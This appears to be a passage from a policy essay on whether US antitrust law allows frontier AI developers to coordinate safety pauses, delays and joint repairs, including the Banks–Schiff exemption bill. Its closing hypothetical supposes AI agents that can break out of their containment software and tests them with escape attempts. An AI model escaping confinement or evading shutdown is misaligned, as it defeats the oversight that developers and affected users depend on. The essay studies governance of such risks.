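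A joint delay is harder to defend because it takes something away from customers, but it could still be useful. The executive order of June 2026 gives the government 30 days with a new model, and a company that wanted to offer 90 might fear losing ground unless its rivals did the same. A joint pause in training would withhold the most from customers, since it holds back products that nobody has designed yet.

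### Why an agreed pause is the hardest case

By June 2026, Anthropic had said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) writes that a coordinated pause may be both the industry's most valuable safety measure and the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

A company that pauses alone mainly changes who is in the lead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called for a six-month pause in an open letter that tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused. An effective pause therefore needs firm commitments, an agreed trigger, a way to check that every company has stopped, and a consequence for any that hasn't. Those same features would prove to a court that the companies had agreed to limit output, which courts ordinarily treat as illegal per se.

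Even if a court applied the rule of reason, it might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' safety argument for banning competitive bidding, calling it a "frontal assault" on the thinking behind the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and the Court would not reconsider that decision for one dangerous industry. AI companies would be making nearly the same argument if they defended a pause by saying that racing makes them careless.

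A narrow pause is easier to defend legally. The engineers' ban applied to simple projects as well as complicated ones, but AI companies could agree to hold back only models that fail a named test, and only until they have fixed the fault. They could argue that they were withholding a defective product and still competing on everything else. Courts also accept some restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs, so an agreement to keep a faulty component switched off during a joint repair would be easier to justify than a halt to all training. Felstead adds that a court might be more lenient because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not the companies' customers.

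The precedents help only modestly. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sports league needs some agreement between competitors to have a product at all, but the colleges' association still lost. AI companies can make their products without one another's agreement, so they would struggle to use even that exception.

The legal risk also depends heavily on how the companies design the pause. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to stop, but severe if they all sign one agreement. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract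 with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a single agreement, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work.

A narrow, verified pause might well be lawful, but the first companies to try one could face years of litigation and, if they lost, triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials had decided not to. The subscribers' lawsuit of September 2026 suggests that private plaintiffs would also sue quickly.

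### Six routes

| Route | Time needed | Protection | Could it cover a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | None | None beyond the usual defences | Perhaps, if very narrow |
| Agency guidance | Months to write, then none | Shows how federal enforcers are likely to act | Only against federal enforcers |
| Business review letter | Eight days for the antibody makers in 2020, often months | States what the Justice Department intends to do about one plan | Only against that department |
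| Research cooperation statute | Time to form a joint venture and notify the agencies | Rule of reason, and actual instead of triple damages | No, it excludes limits on output |
| Section 708 agreement | Normally more than ten days | Defence against civil and criminal suits | Possibly, if officials sponsor it |
| Banks–Schiff exemption, if enacted | Time to write a notice | Defence against antitrust suits, including private ones | Yes |

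The National Cooperative Research and Production Act suits planned projects better than emergencies. Just Security argues that a researcher who has just found a dangerous fault needs to call a rival that day, long before anyone could draw up a formal venture. Felstead proposes amending the act to allow limits on output where these demonstrably reduce a specific risk, through a transparent, reviewable and time-limited process.

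In December 2024, the Justice Department and FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. On 23 February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, according to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, had voted against the withdrawal. But in September he questioned AI companies' sincerity in asking for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

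A section 708 agreement has a similar political problem, because an official has to sponsor it. An administration that calls the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging" may not want to sponsor a pause. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to make developers stop when their models reach specified capabilities, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but that this is also the least likely solution in the near term.

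### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of risk:

- theft or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
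- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that people can no longer properly oversee or shut down
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- weak security that exposes AI to intruders

Companies could share information, staff and computing power to deal with these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, training or testing of AI, provided they first sent the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. They would not have to wait for a reply.

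If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. That could be hard for a market leader. A plaintiff would surely quote Amodei's remark that a coordinated slowdown would let developers take time for safety work without losing commercial advantage.

A summary of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) from Sen. Adam Schiff's office lists price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts among the practices that would stay illegal. In the bill itself, that list restricts only the sharing of information and assistance. For an agreed delay, the bill instead requires that the purpose be safety.

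The bill does much less to protect safeguards. It has no sunset clause and no list of required tests. Because it covers agreements to limit "testing, or evaluation", companies could ask for protection when they agree to test less. There can be good reasons to test less, because a badly contained test is itself dangerous, as the Hugging Face incident showed. But companies in a hurry could persuade themselves that a long evaluation was the greater risk. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop joint conduct that was likely to increase the overall danger, but officials would have to spot it first, and the public would never see the notice.

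The exemption's place in the annual defence bill was still uncertain in the autumn. On 13 July Schiff and Banks filed an earlier version as an amendment (no. 6561 in that day's Congressional Record), which remained available for the Senate to consider but had not been voted on. It would have protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay, while the later bill also protects the agreement to delay. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) went to the Judiciary Committee.

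On 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House-passed version with a Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. On 12 November, Democrats were trying to remove a different measure, according to Ioanes (2026) in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*. The final text was still unsettled in these reports, so companies had no exemption to rely on in a crisis that autumn.

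### Is an exemption worth the risk?

The Just Security article makes the strongest case for the bill. Its authors are not neutral, because they helped develop the proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which supports the bill. They argue that guidance cannot stop private lawsuits or claims under state law, and cite cybersecurity as an example. In April 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Many companies remained nervous, and Congress passed a law to protect them in December 2015, after a 20-month delay that would be long for AI.

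*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. The suspicion is reasonable, since Law360 reported that the companies approached both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. It applies less well to the Banks–Schiff bill, which makes companies prove their purpose. A company can also want both safety and a protected lead, so the wording of an exemption matters more than its supporters' sincerity.

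Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a statutory exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another wanted the government to regulate AI in advance and leave antitrust law unchanged.

One of the experts saw a problem with guidance, the panel's preferred solution, and thought *Professional Engineers* might prevent agencies from weighing safety against competition at all. If so, guidance could reassure companies about sharing warnings and testing each other's models, but it could do little for an agreed pause, since a private plaintiff could still sue the companies in a court bound by that case. This is a good argument for using guidance for most forms of cooperation and a separate, narrow law for delays.

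### Terms that would keep safeguards

None of the six routes requires companies to keep their safety tests. A government or the companies would have to write that requirement into the agreement.

**The agreement could name tests that no company may waive.** Alaga and Schuett's scheme comes close to this, because work resumes only once a model meets its safety thresholds. The nine vaccine makers similarly promised not to apply for approval before a phase 3 trial. For AI, the tests might check whether a model can escape its test environment and whether engineers can shut it down. The list has to be short because these tests can't be rushed. Companies facing a ten-day deadline would probably break a rule that required three weeks of testing.

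An agreement could require anyone who waives a test to write down why, who approved the waiver and when someone will run the test later. This would extend the rule in Section 708, which already requires companies to keep records of their cooperation, but not of the tests they drop. The record might take an hour to write, and it would make a deferred test harder to forget. It would have been useful at OpenAI, where executives reportedly pressed for faster testing despite warnings from staff.

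**Sharing failed tests.** Felstead recommends that developers tell one another about incidents and near misses, and Alaga and Schuett's scheme depends on it. The polio vaccine makers showed the danger of each firm keeping its failures to itself. A report is quick to write, but legal review may take longer because a failed test can reveal what an unreleased model can do. The Banks–Schiff bill would help by protecting such sharing if the recipient has reasonable controls on how its staff use the information.

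One proposed term would give an outside body the power to stop work. Alaga and Schuett's common auditor would have this power, while the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would mainly inspect and report. Evaluators who already know a company's systems could begin on the first day, but newcomers might need most of a week to understand them. If evaluators mistakenly ordered a repair to stop, users would be exposed for longer.

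**Limited first use.** Just Security mentions a forthcoming report by Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, on whether releasing models to trusted partners first could slow distillation, in which others copy a model by training on its outputs. Coordination matters because copyists could turn to any developer that released its model widely. Limited release also catches faults while few people are exposed, which is partly why the Navy sent its first proximity fuzes to three ships. However, everyone else has to wait days or weeks, and if the product is a security fix, they are unprotected in the meantime.

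Felstead wants any permission to limit output to be temporary. A **sunset clause** would ensure this without causing delay during the emergency, but it can cause trouble later. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the protections in the 2015 cybersecurity law now depend on a stopgap that runs to 11 December 2026, and that banks and utilities want Congress to extend them to 2035. It would be better to put a short limit on each joint delay and a much longer one on the law. Companies would then always know that they could share a warning, but would have to justify a delay again after, say, 30 days.

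### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies also have policies that depend on what their rivals do. Felstead (March 2026) quotes a clause in OpenAI's charter in which the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project with compatible values if it comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

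This clause would relax competition without changing OpenAI's safety rules. But nobody has defined which projects qualify or what counts as close. To carry out the promise, OpenAI would need the other company's consent, and the resulting agreement might unlawfully limit output.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, let the company relax its safeguard requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI had to announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

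Lowering safeguards in response to a rival makes some sense, since a safeguard does less good if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But a rule that OpenAI's safeguards must be stronger than the rival's sets no fixed minimum. If the rival cuts its safeguards again, OpenAI may do so too. In a joint emergency project, one company's written waiver could become another's reason to drop the same test. The companies would need to agree at the start that one company's waiver does not justify another's.

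### Ten days to repair a shared fault

Suppose three fictional developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, use the same software to confine their AI agents. Alder discovers that an agent can break out of it. All three switch their agents off that day. Hospitals and power companies can manage without the agents for ten days, so the developers have that long to repair the software together.

The three companies write a fix on days 1 to 3 and allow one day for review. On day 5 they test the fix by having agents try to escape 3,000 times. This would take one company three days, but the three split the work and finish in one. An outside evaluator then needs four days to make another 12,000 attempts.

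Under existing law, the AI companies' lawyers approve the joint repair but warn them not to agree on when to switch the agents back on. Cedar is losing customers and restarts its agents on day 6, and the others follow within hours. Under the Banks–Schiff exemption, the AI companies send the Justice Department a notice on day 1 and agree to wait for the evaluator. Hospitals and power companies get their agents back under close supervision on day 10, and everyone else waits five more days.

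| Safeguard | Ordinary practice | Existing law | Banks–Schiff exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Three days | One day: shortened | One day: shortened |
| 3,000 escape attempts | Before use | Before use: kept | Before use: kept |
| Outside evaluator's test | Before use | While customers use the agents: overlapped | Before use: kept |
| Limited first use | Five days | None: skipped | Five days: kept |
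| 30-day check for slower faults | Before general use | Afterwards: deferred | Afterwards: deferred |

The evaluator's test could matter a great deal. If the repaired software still fails once in 2,000 attempts, the companies' own test has a 22% chance of missing the problem:

(1 − 1/2,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.22

The evaluator has a 99.8% chance of finding it. Under existing law, customers would already be using the agents by then.

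The exemption would not guarantee the better result, because the bill would also protect an agreement to restart on day 6 without an evaluator if the companies could prove that its purpose was safety. Existing law does not force Cedar to hurry either. Each company could decide separately to wait for the evaluator, as OpenAI decided alone to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The companies' lawyers might also conclude that a common restart date was a necessary part of the joint repair, but they would have to be confident of that within days.

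A business review letter requested on day 1 would arrive on day 9, three days after Cedar's restart, if the Justice Department moved as fast as it did for the antibody makers. A new section 708 agreement would take longer because the sponsor must normally consult the antitrust agencies at least ten days before talking to the companies. The faster procedure is available only after an event has degraded or destroyed critical infrastructure. Officials would need an agreement in place before the crisis, with the required tests written into it. A federal employee could then attend the companies' first meeting on day 1.
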